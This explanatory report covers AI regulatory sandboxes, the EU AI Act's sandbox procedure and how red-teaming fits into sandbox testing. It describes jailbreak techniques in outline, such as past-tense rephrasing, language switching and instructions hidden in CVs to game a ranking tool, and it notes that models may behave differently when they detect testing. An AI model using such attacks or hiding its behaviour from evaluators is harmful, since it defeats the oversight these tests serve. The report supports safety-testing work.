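# Regulatory sandboxes for testing AI safety standards and red-teaming, and whether they favour well-resourced firms

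## What is a regulatory sandbox, and why use one to test AI safety practices?

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited programme in which selected firms develop or test a new product together with a regulator. In some programmes the regulator relaxes a rule for the duration, while in others every rule stays in force and the firm gets advice or a structured test of its product. Governments first ran sandboxes for financial products and now run them for artificial intelligence, partly to try out safety practices that have no settled standard yet.

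In software, a sandbox is an isolated computing environment where a programmer can run unfinished or untrusted code without a fault reaching the rest of the system. Financial regulators borrowed the name from software, according to *Sandboxes for AI* (2025), a survey by the Datasphere Initiative, a think tank that tracks these programmes. A company in a regulatory sandbox may well run its AI model inside a computing sandbox, but the regulatory sandbox itself is an arrangement between organisations, with an application, a plan and an end date. Some consist of little more than meetings.

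### Origin and spread

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, announced its sandbox in November 2015, after the Treasury asked whether the idea was feasible. The FCA's reply, *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), proposed a "safe space" where businesses could try out new products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". New firms had to pay for and obtain authorisation before they could find out whether anyone wanted their service. Authorised firms worried that the regulator might later punish them for an experiment. The FCA cited estimates that regulatory uncertainty can lengthen the time to market by about a third and lower a company's valuation by about 15%, though both figures came from medical technology and pharmaceuticals, not finance.

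Its worked example was automated investment advice. A firm would open its advice software to a limited number of customers, and human advisers would review each recommendation before any trade went through. The firm would learn how people respond to the software and how the algorithm compares with a human adviser, with little risk to customers.

The programme opened for applications in June 2016, with two six-month test periods a year. To enter, a firm had to show that its idea was new, that consumers stood to benefit, that it needed the sandbox and that it was ready to test. Each firm got a case officer from the regulator and had to write a final report. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), 146 firms applied across the first two rounds, the regulator accepted 50, and 41 of those went on to test.

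Other countries copied the model quickly. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) found 73 sandboxes in 57 jurisdictions, and an accompanying World Bank brief (2020) reported that more than half of the financial ones started in 2018 or 2019. Regulators in telecommunications, transport, utilities, aviation and data protection also adopted the idea. By July 2026, the Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) listed 263 sandboxes in 93 countries, including 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries. Of the AI sandboxes, 38 had started since the beginning of 2024. The European Union's AI Act, which requires every member state to have an AI sandbox, accounts for part of the growth.

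The count of 90 is generous. It includes general technology programmes that test AI alongside other technologies, and a few initiatives that do not call themselves sandboxes. It also includes 23 that the Datasphere Initiative classes as "operational", meaning they mainly provide data, software or computing infrastructure. Another 49 are primarily regulatory, and 18 combine the two.

### What a sandbox can offer

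Official bodies disagree on whether a sandbox has to involve relief from rules. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes sandboxes as schemes in which participating firms "obtain a waiver from specific legal provisions or compliance processes". A later OECD article, *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, says there is no universally accepted definition. It is more useful to look at what a participant receives, which can be relief from a rule, guidance on what a rule means, supervised technical testing, or a mixture of these.

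In Utah, the first American state to run an AI sandbox, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can grant a company up to two years of what the state calls "regulatory mitigation" while the company runs a pilot. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, the office can exempt the company from a state law, cap its fines, or give it time to fix a violation before any penalty. A regulator can grant relief only within its own authority, so an exemption in Utah does not protect a company from claims under Californian or federal law. The FCA similarly cautioned that its promises not to take enforcement action did not affect a firm's liability to its customers.

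The French data protection authority, CNIL, cannot exempt anyone from European data protection law, so it gives sandbox participants guidance on what the law requires of them. In 2024 it worked with France Travail, the public employment service, on a generative AI tool for jobseekers. The law requires an organisation to collect no more personal data than it needs, but it is hard to know what that means for a system into which people can type anything. CNIL recommended standardised prompts that direct users to enter as little personal data as possible, and filters that block terms related to sensitive data.

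Singapore concentrates on technical testing. Its Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations from nine countries, all deploying AI applications, with 16 specialist testing firms. The OECD reports that one chatbot handled queries in English safely but leaked confidential information when a tester wrote to it in Mandarin. A waiver would not have revealed that fault, and legal advice probably wouldn't have either. This difference between programmes is crucial for AI safety because a firm can complete a sandbox built on relief or guidance without anyone having attacked its system.

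### The vocabulary of AI testing

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, with a stated scoring method. For example, a bank that wants to offer its customers a chatbot might ask it a thousand typical questions and count how many answers are wrong and how many reveal another customer's details. A *benchmark* is a fixed, standardised set of questions that anyone can use to compare AI systems.

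*Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, so that its developer can fix the weakness. The attackers may be people, automated systems or both. Unlike a benchmark, a red team adapts. When the chatbot refuses to disclose an account balance, the tester can pose as a bank employee, switch languages, or split the request into harmless-looking pieces. An input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent is a *jailbreak*. Some are very simple. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science written for policymakers, cites research in which rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training.

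A *technical standard* is a document, usually from a recognised standards body, that sets out an agreed way to build, measure or test something. A standard for red-teaming might specify who attacks the system, how many attempts they make, what access they have and what counts as a success. In a *conformity assessment*, a provider shows that a product meets legal requirements before selling it. The EU AI Act requires one for high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring and for medical devices. In most cases the provider carries out the assessment itself.

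Legal duties, standards, testing and conformity assessment depend on one another. Legislators write a duty in general terms, for example that a system must be robust, and a standard defines those terms in a way an engineer can check. Evaluations and red-teaming then supply the evidence, and in the conformity assessment somebody decides whether it is sufficient. Without the standard, the company and the regulator both have to guess how much testing is enough.

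### Why the standards are hard to write first

In more settled fields, standards are written first, and bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology run test environments for checking products against them. The Datasphere Initiative points out that AI does not yet have standards of this sort, and suggests that some sandboxes could be forerunners of such environments. The OECD described a similar problem in 2023, when AI standards and AI sandboxes were both at an early stage and the development of each needed lessons from the other.

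One reason for the delay is that the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation takes years. For instance, some lawmakers tied legal duties to the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers have since found that they can also make a model more capable by giving it more computation while it answers, which a training threshold does not capture. Tests also become outdated, because a benchmark no longer separates safer models from less safe ones once most models score near the top.

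Researchers have not settled what red-teaming is. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper from January 2026, notes that automated methods have blurred the line between red-teaming and benchmarking. It also examines when an attack success rate, the share of attacks that work, measures a system's safety. For example, a rule that no more than 5% of jailbreak attempts may succeed would mean very little unless it also specified which attempts to use, how many tries each attacker gets, and who judges the result.

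A harder problem is that results depend on how people use the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models, so a company relying on the benchmark would have missed the change. Models are also getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, and may behave differently when tested.

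Red-teaming catches some of the problems that benchmarks miss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it effective at finding vulnerabilities, but warns that red teams sometimes miss them and that systems which behave safely in simple, controlled settings often fail in more complex ones. The findings also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use. A short exercise with limited access that finds no vulnerabilities is therefore weak evidence of safety.

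Developers also know more about their models than regulators do. They know what data they trained a model on, what went wrong during development and how the model did on their internal tests. They keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for good commercial or security reasons, so a regulator drafting a testing standard often has to rely on published summaries and whatever companies volunteer.

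A sandbox is a plausible response to all of this. The regulator can watch a particular system in the setting where people will use it, ask for documents it would not otherwise see, and change the tests for the next group of participants if the earlier ones worked poorly. It can also find out whether a proposed requirement is unworkable or too easy to satisfy before imposing it on everyone.

The case for sandboxes is plausible but unproven. The OECD reports that regulators often lack the technical expertise to supervise complex AI systems, which could limit what they learn from observing them in a sandbox. It also finds that turning sandbox results into better regulation remains difficult even in Korea, which has long experience of regulatory experiments. It considers sandboxes less useful where the risks are low or the rules are already well established.

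### Better testing, and for whom?

The first of two questions is whether sandboxes improve safety testing. To do so, they would have to uncover faults that a company would have missed, and the methods that work would have to be adopted into standards. A programme could fall short of this and still look successful because its participants were satisfied and its final report was well produced.

The other is whether the benefits go mainly to well-resourced firms. Participants can get free access to a regulator's thinking, a quicker route to market and a credential to show investors and customers. The Datasphere Initiative likens participation to a "badge of honor". Places are limited, and the same report notes concern about fair access to markets when a regulator restricts entry, particularly where participants gain temporary flexibility or an early view of future policy. The FCA opened its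 sandbox to firms of any size, but this helps a company less if it has no staff free to complete the application.

The questions are also connected. If regulators base standards on what they learn in sandboxes, and most of the firms inside have lawyers and a testing team, the standards may suit such firms, and all other firms would then have to meet them.

Much of the available data on whether sandboxes favour well-resourced firms compares big companies with small ones, but size is a poor measure of resources. In EU usage, a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) has fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets. The Datasphere Initiative uses "start-up" for companies generally no more than five to ten years old with low revenue (typically under about $3 million a year), rather than as a size class. Neither label is a good guide to how much money investors have put in.

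A high share of SMEs among a programme's participants shows that it admits companies with few employees, but not whether it admits companies with little money or expertise. For example, an AI company with 60 employees, almost no sales and $200 million in venture capital could count as both a start-up and an SME. Most of its employees could be machine-learning engineers, and it could afford specialist lawyers, computing power and an outside red team. A regional bus operator with 400 employees would count as a large enterprise even if none of them had ever evaluated a model. In a sandbox for AI scheduling software, the bus operator would struggle and the AI company would not.

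## How does a company go through an AI sandbox under European law?

Articles 57 and 58 of the EU's AI Act set out the purpose of the mandatory national sandboxes and what participants get from them. They leave most of the procedure to an implementing regulation, a more detailed law that the Act empowers the European Commission to adopt. The Commission released a draft on 2 December 2025 and adopted the final text, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, on 10 November 2026.

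The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) sets out the procedure article by article. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law, reproduces the final regulation's recitals, the numbered explanations that come before the articles. These recitals match most of the draft but differ from it on fees, templates and how authorities choose participants.

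A hypothetical company in Portugal with 30 employees is developing software to rank job applicants. The Act classes hiring software as high-risk, so before selling it the company will have to manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation and make sure that a person can oversee the system. The company doesn't know how some of these requirements apply to a ranking tool. Entering a sandbox is voluntary, but the company would like an answer before it has paying customers.

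### Applying for a place

Any provider or prospective provider, public or private, can apply. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. An organisation that only uses someone else's system is a deployer, which can't apply alone but can join a provider's application as a partner. A bus operator that buys its scheduling software would therefore need the software's maker to apply with it. The Portuguese company might partner with an employer willing to try the tool.

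Under the draft, the system must not yet be on the market or in use, unless the provider is about to modify it substantially.

To choose among eligible applications, the draft gives authorities five criteria:

1. Whether the company needs the sandbox because of a specific regulatory or practical problem. The Portuguese company might ask what counts as human oversight when a recruiter receives a ranked list of 400 people and reads the top 20. The final recitals also count the lack of a suitable place to test.
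2. How much the authority would learn, and whether the lesson would carry over to others in the sector. A question that every maker of hiring software faces is better than one about a quirk of a single product.
3. How far the project serves the public interest and EU policy.
4. How mature and economically viable the proposal is.
5. How innovative the system is.

Under the final recitals, a system can qualify as innovative if its technology is new or if it applies existing technology to a new use. It can also qualify if the company has found a new way to comply with the law, protect fundamental rights or improve the system's safety. An ordinary ranking model with an unusual method of detecting discrimination could therefore count as innovative.

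The recitals are also less strict about maturity than the draft. They let an authority consider maturity in light of its own capacity, and they do not mention economic viability. That may help early-stage companies, although a well-funded company will usually find it easier to present a proposal that looks finished.

The draft does not assign weights to the criteria, and authorities can add criteria of their own if these are reasonable, proportionate and justified, so two authorities could choose differently among the same applicants under the same rules. Authorities can also focus on particular sectors for a time, especially in the early years when staff are scarce. A good application for hiring software might then fail because the authority is concentrating on hospitals and energy.

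The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58* gives the authority three months from the application to decide. A rejected company can appeal, whether the authority found it ineligible or preferred other applicants. According to the final recitals, the company should have the right to be heard and to see the file, and the authority should have to give reasons. The appeal is a safeguard, but it follows national procedures for administrative decisions, so its speed will vary, and a start-up may well run out of money or launch its product before it gets an answer.

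The draft's eligibility criteria don't require the company to use the Portuguese sandbox. Article 58 requires participation to have the same legal effects across the Union, so the company could look elsewhere for a sandbox with more experience or a shorter queue. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a note for members of parliament, warns that providers might instead look for the least stringent one. It predicts that some national authorities will have more resources than others, which would make the problem worse.

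The Commission responded by making the paperwork uniform. The draft only required authorities to "take into account" templates from the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together representatives of the member states. Under the final recitals, authorities should apply the templates and change them only where strictly necessary. This should save effort for a company that applies in several countries, but it won't do much to make authorities equally strict, since they can use the same form and still apply different standards.

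### Priority and fees

SMEs get priority if they meet the criteria and have a registered office or a branch in the EU. The Commission's reason is that they have limited administrative resources for working out what the Act requires. Priority does not guarantee a place. The draft sets no quota and does not explain how an authority should weigh a small company's application against a stronger one from a large company.

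Participation is also free for SMEs, except for exceptional costs. The draft defines these as costs beyond what the authority could reasonably have expected from the agreed plan. An authority might, for example, have to hire an outside laboratory after an unexpected result. It must warn participants about the possibility of such costs before they start, and an invoice must show which costs arose and how it calculated them. The final recitals extend the same terms to public bodies.

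Everyone else may have to pay. The draft allowed a fee "proportionate to the costs incurred", and the final recitals allow authorities to charge the actual cost of their services, on terms that do not discriminate between companies. The draft also required companies without an office or branch in the EU to pay a participation fee and appoint an authorised representative who can be held liable for their participation.

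| Applicant | Priority at a national sandbox | Payment to the authority |
|---|---|---|
| SME with an office or branch in the EU | Yes, if it meets the criteria | Exceptional costs only |
| Public body | No | Exceptional costs only |
| Company larger than an SME | No | Up to the actual cost |
| Company without an office or branch in the EU | No | A participation fee, under the draft |

EU state aid rules restrict subsidies, which could include free help from a public authority. According to the recitals, however, advice, supervision and support for conformity assessment are usually an exercise of public powers, not an economic service. State aid rules still apply if a sandbox also offers something commercial.

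The fee exemption covers only what the authority would otherwise charge. The Portuguese company still has to pay the engineers who run the tests, the person who fills in the forms and any lawyer who checks them. It has 30 employees, so losing two engineers for several months could easily cost it more than the fee it avoids.

### The sandbox plan

Once the authority has accepted the application, the two sides agree on a sandbox plan. The draft wants this to happen "without undue delay" but sets no time limit. The plan has to cover at least:

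- the company, its system and what it wants to achieve
- the timetable, with an end date
- the legal requirements that the project will examine
- whether the system processes personal data
- safeguards against risks and a way to report serious incidents, where the risks call for them
- any plan for testing in real-world conditions.

If the Portuguese company's plan covers the legal requirements on human oversight and data quality but not cybersecurity, the company will get no help with cybersecurity, and the documents it receives at the end will not cover it either. A narrow plan is quicker and cheaper, which makes it somewhat tempting.

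The draft requires safeguards and, where relevant, a testing plan, but it does not require the parties to red-team the system or specify who should do so. One authority could insist on red-teaming the ranking tool and have someone submit CVs with hidden instructions to the model, while another might only review documents.

Because the tool processes applicants' personal data, the data protection authority has to take part and supervise that side of the project. The final recitals would also involve bodies that protect fundamental rights when a project touches on their work, which for hiring software could mean an equality body. Involving more authorities should reduce surprises later, but it also means more people have to agree.

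The company should also mark anything confidential in the plan, because under the draft the authority can presume that it may disclose anything left unmarked. Both sides can change the plan later by agreement.

### Testing, extension and suspension

During the project, the authority helps the company identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, test the system and check whether its fixes work. Under Article 57, the authority must also explain what it expects and how the company can meet the Act's requirements, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter VI*, an online edition of this part of the Act. The final recitals encourage authorities to provide testing infrastructure or refer participants to it, so they do not need their own laboratories. They can, for instance, refer companies to the Testing and Experimentation Facilities, EU-backed sites for trying out AI products.

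If the company wants to test the tool on real vacancies, it has to agree on terms and safeguards with the authority, and the testing plan becomes part of the sandbox plan. For AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, the authority responsible for those products also has to be involved.

Article 58 requires a project's length to be appropriate to its complexity and scale, but EU law sets no fixed period. The draft adds the authority's capacity as a factor. Both sides can agree to extend the project for a good reason, but under the draft they must decide at least 30 days before it is due to end.

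The authority can suspend the tests or the company's participation, temporarily or permanently, when it sees no way to mitigate a problem. The draft lists three situations in which it may reach that conclusion: the company has broken the terms of the plan, the tests have revealed significant risks that nobody can effectively reduce, or the company itself asks to stop and gives reasons. The authority must then inform the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act. If the ranking tool marked down women who had taken parental leave, the company would first get a chance to fix it, and suspension would follow only if the fix failed.

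### The written proof and the exit report

A participant can leave with two documents. One is written proof, which the authority issues if the company asks for it. The draft requires this proof to show which activities the company successfully carried out, which legal requirements the project evaluated and whether the company completed the project, but not whether the system is safe.

The other is the exit report, which the draft requires the authority to provide within two months after participation ends. It includes everything in the written proof and describes the main regulatory problems, how the parties resolved them, which tools or benchmarks they tried, any serious incidents and what others could learn from the project. The authority publishes it only if the company agrees, although it can release key findings that are not confidential.

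According to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, an explanation by Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, a sandbox is partly meant to make its lessons available to all AI innovators. A company that has paid its engineers to solve a problem may not want to share the solution with competitors.

Market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, can later ask the sandbox authority for more information about the system, and under the draft the sandbox authority has to supply it. They could therefore learn about a weakness that the company disclosed during the sandbox. This is good for safety if the company has fixed the weakness, but it could also discourage companies from showing the sandbox authority their worst results, which are the ones it would learn most from.

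### What a participant gains

The best-known benefit is protection from administrative fines. If a participant keeps to the plan and the terms, and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities will not fine it for breaching the AI Act. The protection also covers other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for that law was actively involved in the supervision and gave guidance on complying with it. The protection applies even if the guidance turns out to be wrong, which is valuable when it is still unclear how to apply a new requirement.

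The value of this protection depends on the company's size. For breaches of the duties on high-risk systems, the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for an SME. The Portuguese company, with sales of €2 million, could be fined at most €60,000. A group with sales of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, so it has far more to gain from the protection in absolute terms.

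For both of them, the protection matters less than it first appears to. The Act does not apply to development and testing before a product reaches the market, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions, so a company that tests only in the laboratory has little exposure to fines. The sentence in Article 57 that grants the protection mentions only prospective providers, while the sentence before it, on liability, mentions both providers and prospective providers. A company that is modifying a system it already sells would do well to ask the authority whether the protection covers it.

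Protection from fines leaves the requirements in place, unlike the relief that Utah offers, and authorities can still order corrections. The participant also remains liable under EU and national law for any damage its experiment causes to others. If the ranking tool unlawfully rejected someone during a test on real vacancies and that person won damages, the company would have to pay. It must also comply on its own with any EU law that the sandbox does not supervise.

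Article 59 contains one exception that comes closer to real relief. It lets participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, but only under strict conditions and only to develop certain systems that serve a substantial public interest in areas such as health, the environment and transport safety. A commercial hiring tool would be unlikely to qualify.

Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies (the independent organisations that assess some products) have to take the written proof and exit report positively into account, to speed up the conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". But neither document gives a presumption of conformity, as following a harmonised standard does. Under that presumption, an authority has to accept that a product meets the corresponding duty unless there is evidence to the contrary. A company leaving a sandbox still has to prove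 that its product complies, and according to the final recitals, its exit does not amount to approval to sell.

This makes the documents more useful for some products than for others. A maker of medical devices often has to wait for a notified body, so a faster assessment could bring its launch forward. Providers of hiring software carry out the assessment themselves, so the Portuguese company has no outside assessment to speed up. It would mainly keep the documents on file in case a market surveillance authority or a cautious customer asks questions later.

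### What the 2026 amendment changed

The AI Act originally required national sandboxes to be running by 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

The delay was hard to avoid. In April 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service pointed out that the Commission had still not adopted the implementing regulation, so governments had to design their sandboxes and recruit and train staff without it. The Commission has since adopted the final rules, giving governments almost nine months from adoption to apply them.

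The amendment also extended some SME privileges, such as simpler technical documentation, to small mid-cap companies, which are too large to count as SMEs but have fewer than 750 staff and limited turnover or assets. They gain little at national sandboxes, because Article 58 still reserves free access for SMEs, and the final recitals give small mid-caps priority only at the EU-level sandbox that the amendment allows the AI Office to set up. A company that grows from 240 employees to 260 can therefore lose both its priority and its free place at a national sandbox.

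The changes already in effect include three new provisions on real-world testing and sandbox access, which have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*, an entry in a database of digital regulation.

The start dates for the duties on high-risk systems also moved, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. These dates fit the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026 that shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

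The new dates leave the Portuguese company very little time. Suppose the national sandbox opens on the last permitted day and the company applies the same day. If the authority takes the full three months, the company gets a decision on its application on 2 November 2027, one month before the high-risk duties begin. It still has to agree on a plan, run the tests and wait up to two months for the exit report. The company would have to delay its launch or start selling without the answers it wanted from the sandbox. A medical device company would have nine months after the decision, which might be enough for a small project.

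### How far member states have got

The number of sandboxes working at the end of 2026 is hard to establish firmly. The European Parliamentary Research Service's note of April 2026 reviews national progress, but it relies on data from 2025 and its categories add up to 26 member states, not 27. It also predates the postponement and the final regulation. A current count would need to separate sandboxes that accept applications under the Act from pilots and plans, since only the first kind is useful to a company that wants to apply today.

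A member state can meet its obligation by running a sandbox jointly with others, as long as companies get an equivalent level of national coverage. This could be the sensible choice for a small country with few AI specialists. The final recitals also encourage pilot projects before a government formally designates its authorities. Spain ran an early pilot and has since drawn up guidelines based on it.

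Germany tested the procedure in a simulation that ended in March 2026. A simulation can reveal unclear forms and disputes over responsibilities, but it can't show whether a written proof shortens a conformity assessment, because that depends on how notified bodies and market surveillance authorities treat real proofs.

Responsibility for supervising AI sandboxes is disputed in Germany. North Rhine-Westphalia plans to become the first German state with its own AI sandbox under the Act. The legal scholar Jonas Botta (2026), in *Gerangel im Sandkasten*, supports the idea but criticises the draft law, which would give supervision inside the sandbox and later market surveillance to different authorities. It would also split the supervision of data protection, which he sees no benefit in doing. He expects disputes over who is in charge, and he expects the law to produce more legal uncertainty than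 innovation.

His concern matters because the main benefit of a sandbox to a company like the Portuguese one is an answer it can rely on. If one authority advises it that a recruiter's review of the top 20 applicants is sufficient oversight, and another disagrees after the launch, the advice was of little use. Companies may speak more openly to an adviser that does not also enforce the law, which is an argument for separating the two roles. But that argument is weak if the enforcement authority can ask the adviser for its information, as the Commission's draft provides.

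### The Council's common principles

On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed in the Council of the EU on a recommendation with common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general. Under the recommendation, governments should set clear conditions on eligibility, liability, intellectual property, confidential information and how a product reaches the market after testing, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). They should also have procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm, make it easier to run sandboxes across borders, and keep administration light for authorities and companies.

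The recommendation is not binding and does not replace the AI Act's rules. The Commission proposed it on 9 September as a framework for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, according to the press release reproduced in Europalov's *(Forslag) Rådsrekommandasjon (EU) .../... om felles prinsipper for regulatoriske sandkasser* (2026). Unlike an AI Act sandbox, a sandbox under these principles can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Such exemptions could matter for an AI product that is also restricted by national rules, such as a delivery robot that local traffic law bans from the pavement. Its maker could get advice on the AI Act in one sandbox but would need another for the traffic rules.

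Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, thinks the proposal is more ambitious than it looks. He reads it as an attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up and build a shared European culture of innovation. For that to happen, governments would have to act on what they learn from their sandboxes, which the recommendation can encourage but not require.

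## How is an AI system tested and red-teamed inside a sandbox?

Many sandboxes give guidance but never test the product. The European Digital Innovation Hubs, a network of EU-backed advice centres for businesses, say that sandboxes provide legal guidance, while the Testing and Experimentation Facilities handle technical testing.

EUSAiR, an EU-funded project that ran pilot sandboxes ahead of the national ones, let applicants ask for "advice and guidance" or for "digital sandboxing", according to a call for participants on a European Commission platform. The project used *digital sandbox* to mean a sandbox that includes structured technical tests, which give the authority evidence it has asked for. The term has no legal standing and does not specify how the testing should work. The pilots had room for up to 90 use cases from companies of all sizes, according to the Bundesnetzagentur. The project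 ended on 30 November 2026, according to CINECA, an Italian supercomputing centre that took part.

Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction under different names in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*. In their "Core" sandbox, the authority inspects the company's controls, such as its risk management procedures and data policies. Their "Extended" sandbox adds experiments on how the system behaves, usually with specialists from outside the authority. They think high-risk systems should normally go through the Extended version, but a company can choose the Core one.

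They illustrate the difference with two invented companies. A start-up with emotion-recognition software spends three months on legal questions and a review of its controls, then moves to a supervised six-month pilot. It skips technical tests in between because it is confident in its own, although nobody else has checked the software. A multinational with a traffic-safety camera goes through three rounds of testing and repair over six months, followed by a large simulation.

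### A protocol for red-teaming

The same paper divides technical testing into six stages: define the objectives, match them to types of test, find published methods, set up the environment, run the tests, and turn the results into feedback. Red-teaming requires further decisions, especially about scoring, that no standard yet settles. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, left red-teaming out of its best-practice document. ISO/IEC, the joint programme of two international standards organisations, is still developing red-teaming guidance under a project registered in April 2025. A related ISO/IEC draft covers how to interpret and document results for systems that generate text. Automated benchmarks are simpler, but NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices even for these as "only beginning to emerge".

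For now, the company and the authority have to write their own protocol into the sandbox plan. For the Portuguese company's ranking tool, it might look like this:

1. Describe the system and its users. Here, applicants write the CVs and a recruiter reads the top 20 of 400. The description should cover the whole product, including its filters and the recruiter's screen, since these can make the same model safer or more dangerous.
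2. Name the harms. An applicant might hide instructions in a CV to move up the list. The tool might mark down women who have taken parental leave. For each harm, the plan should note who would suffer and how badly.
3. Choose the tests. Red-teaming suits the hidden instructions. For parental leave, it is better to compare pairs of CVs that differ only in the leave. If nobody has a test for a harm, the plan should list that harm as untested.
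4. Fix the scoring rule and the pass mark. An attack could count as successful if the CV reaches the top 20 with the hidden text but not without it. The pass mark could be a success rate of no more than 5%.
5. Run the tests. The testers save the version of the tool, its settings, every attempt and every result, so that someone else can repeat the work.
6. Repair the tool. The developer finds out why the attacks worked and changes the tool, for instance by removing text that a human reader could not see.
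7. Run the tests again. This run should include the old attacks, some new ones that the developer has not seen, and ordinary CVs, because a filter that stops attacks may also reject honest applicants.
8. Record what remains. The report lists the attacks that still work, the harms that nobody tested, and who accepted the remaining risk and why.

The scoring rule has to be set before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the company could learn that 45 attacks reached the top 20 and then argue that only the top 10 matters. The number of attempts also has to be fixed in advance. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attack methods on three openly available language models. On one model, a method that led another by 32 percentage points fell 50 points behind it after the researchers changed how many answers each method could collect and how one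 of them searched.

CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), a policy note that collects the views of regulators, lawyers and researchers, includes a proposal that legislators fix the procedure and expected outputs before a sandbox experiment starts. Another contributor objects to calling sandboxes laboratories, because they usually lack a hypothesis and a method that would guarantee reproducible results. Both points seem right. Writing the protocol in advance will make it harder to change the criteria for success later, though it won't make a sandbox project scientific.

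The note also treats technical benchmarks as only part of the evidence. It suggests measuring how often people override a system and whether they can actually stop it. For the ranking tool, testers could rank an obviously unsuitable applicant third and see how many recruiters notice. If most do, a successful attack on the model does less damage.

### The EUSAiR pilot

One EUSAiR pilot followed roughly this sequence. In *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026) describe how an Italian start-up brought in a conversational assistant that uses a large language model to produce data protection impact assessments. European data protection law requires organisations to carry out these assessments before handling personal data in ways that are likely to put people at high risk. The assistant leads the user through a structured conversation in English, French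 or Italian.

A product manager and a developer represented the start-up. The Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (LIST) supplied an external tester. The EUSAiR consortium supplied legal experts and stood in for the competent authority.

The team used StrongREJECT, a public benchmark for jailbreaks, and a second test that LIST built for this purpose. The second test measured how well the assistant completed assessments in different languages and with different underlying models.

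In the first StrongREJECT run, the assistant was vulnerable to what the paper calls a "non-trivial proportion" of the attacks. The product manager and the developer added guardrails to restrict what the assistant would do and ran the benchmark again. The second run showed an "observable improvement" in resistance. The legal experts interpreted the remaining risk, and the test report became an appendix to the exit report.

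This is encouraging, because outside testing found a weakness and the company reduced it before the product reached the market. But the paper doesn't give the number of attempts or the success rate for either run, so a "non-trivial proportion" could be 5% or 50%. It's also unclear whether the second run included attacks the developer had not already seen, or whether the guardrails made the assistant refuse legitimate questions. A data protection assistant has to discuss surveillance, leaks and sensitive data, so an overcautious filter could make it much less useful. The paper reports no results from the second test.

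It is also hard to tell how much the sandbox contributed. StrongREJECT is free and public, so the start-up could have run it alone, though it might not have thought to do so or known how to interpret the result. According to Buscemi and colleagues, the technical, legal and subject experts interpreted the same results differently, which suggests that it was useful to involve them all.

Most of the paper is about the Configurator, open-source software that LIST and its partners are developing for this kind of work. A user fills in a questionnaire about an AI system, and a language model turns the answers into a standard profile. The user then picks tests from a catalogue, which so far includes ten tools. An engine runs the tests, a database stores the results in a common format, and dashboards present them differently to engineers, lawyers and officials. The software then generates the report.

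The pilot used only the common data format, the dashboard and the report generator, not the questionnaire or the engine. The testers ran both tests outside the software and imported the results. The pilot also produced no tamper-evident logs, which would let an authority detect altered results. The paper acknowledges these limits and treats the pilot as evidence that the parts used are feasible. LIST helped to build the software, tested the assistant and wrote up the outcome, so an independent trial would provide stronger evidence.

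The questionnaire may need the most scrutiny. During internal use, the language model sometimes put a system in the wrong sector or described the affected groups incompletely. If the profile of the ranking tool mentioned recruiters but not applicants, the user might not look for discrimination tests. Users can correct the profile by hand, but only if they notice the mistake.

### How StrongREJECT scores an answer

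Many earlier jailbreak tests counted an attack as successful whenever the model did not refuse, even if its answer was nonsense. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark designed to measure how useful the answer would be to someone with bad intentions.

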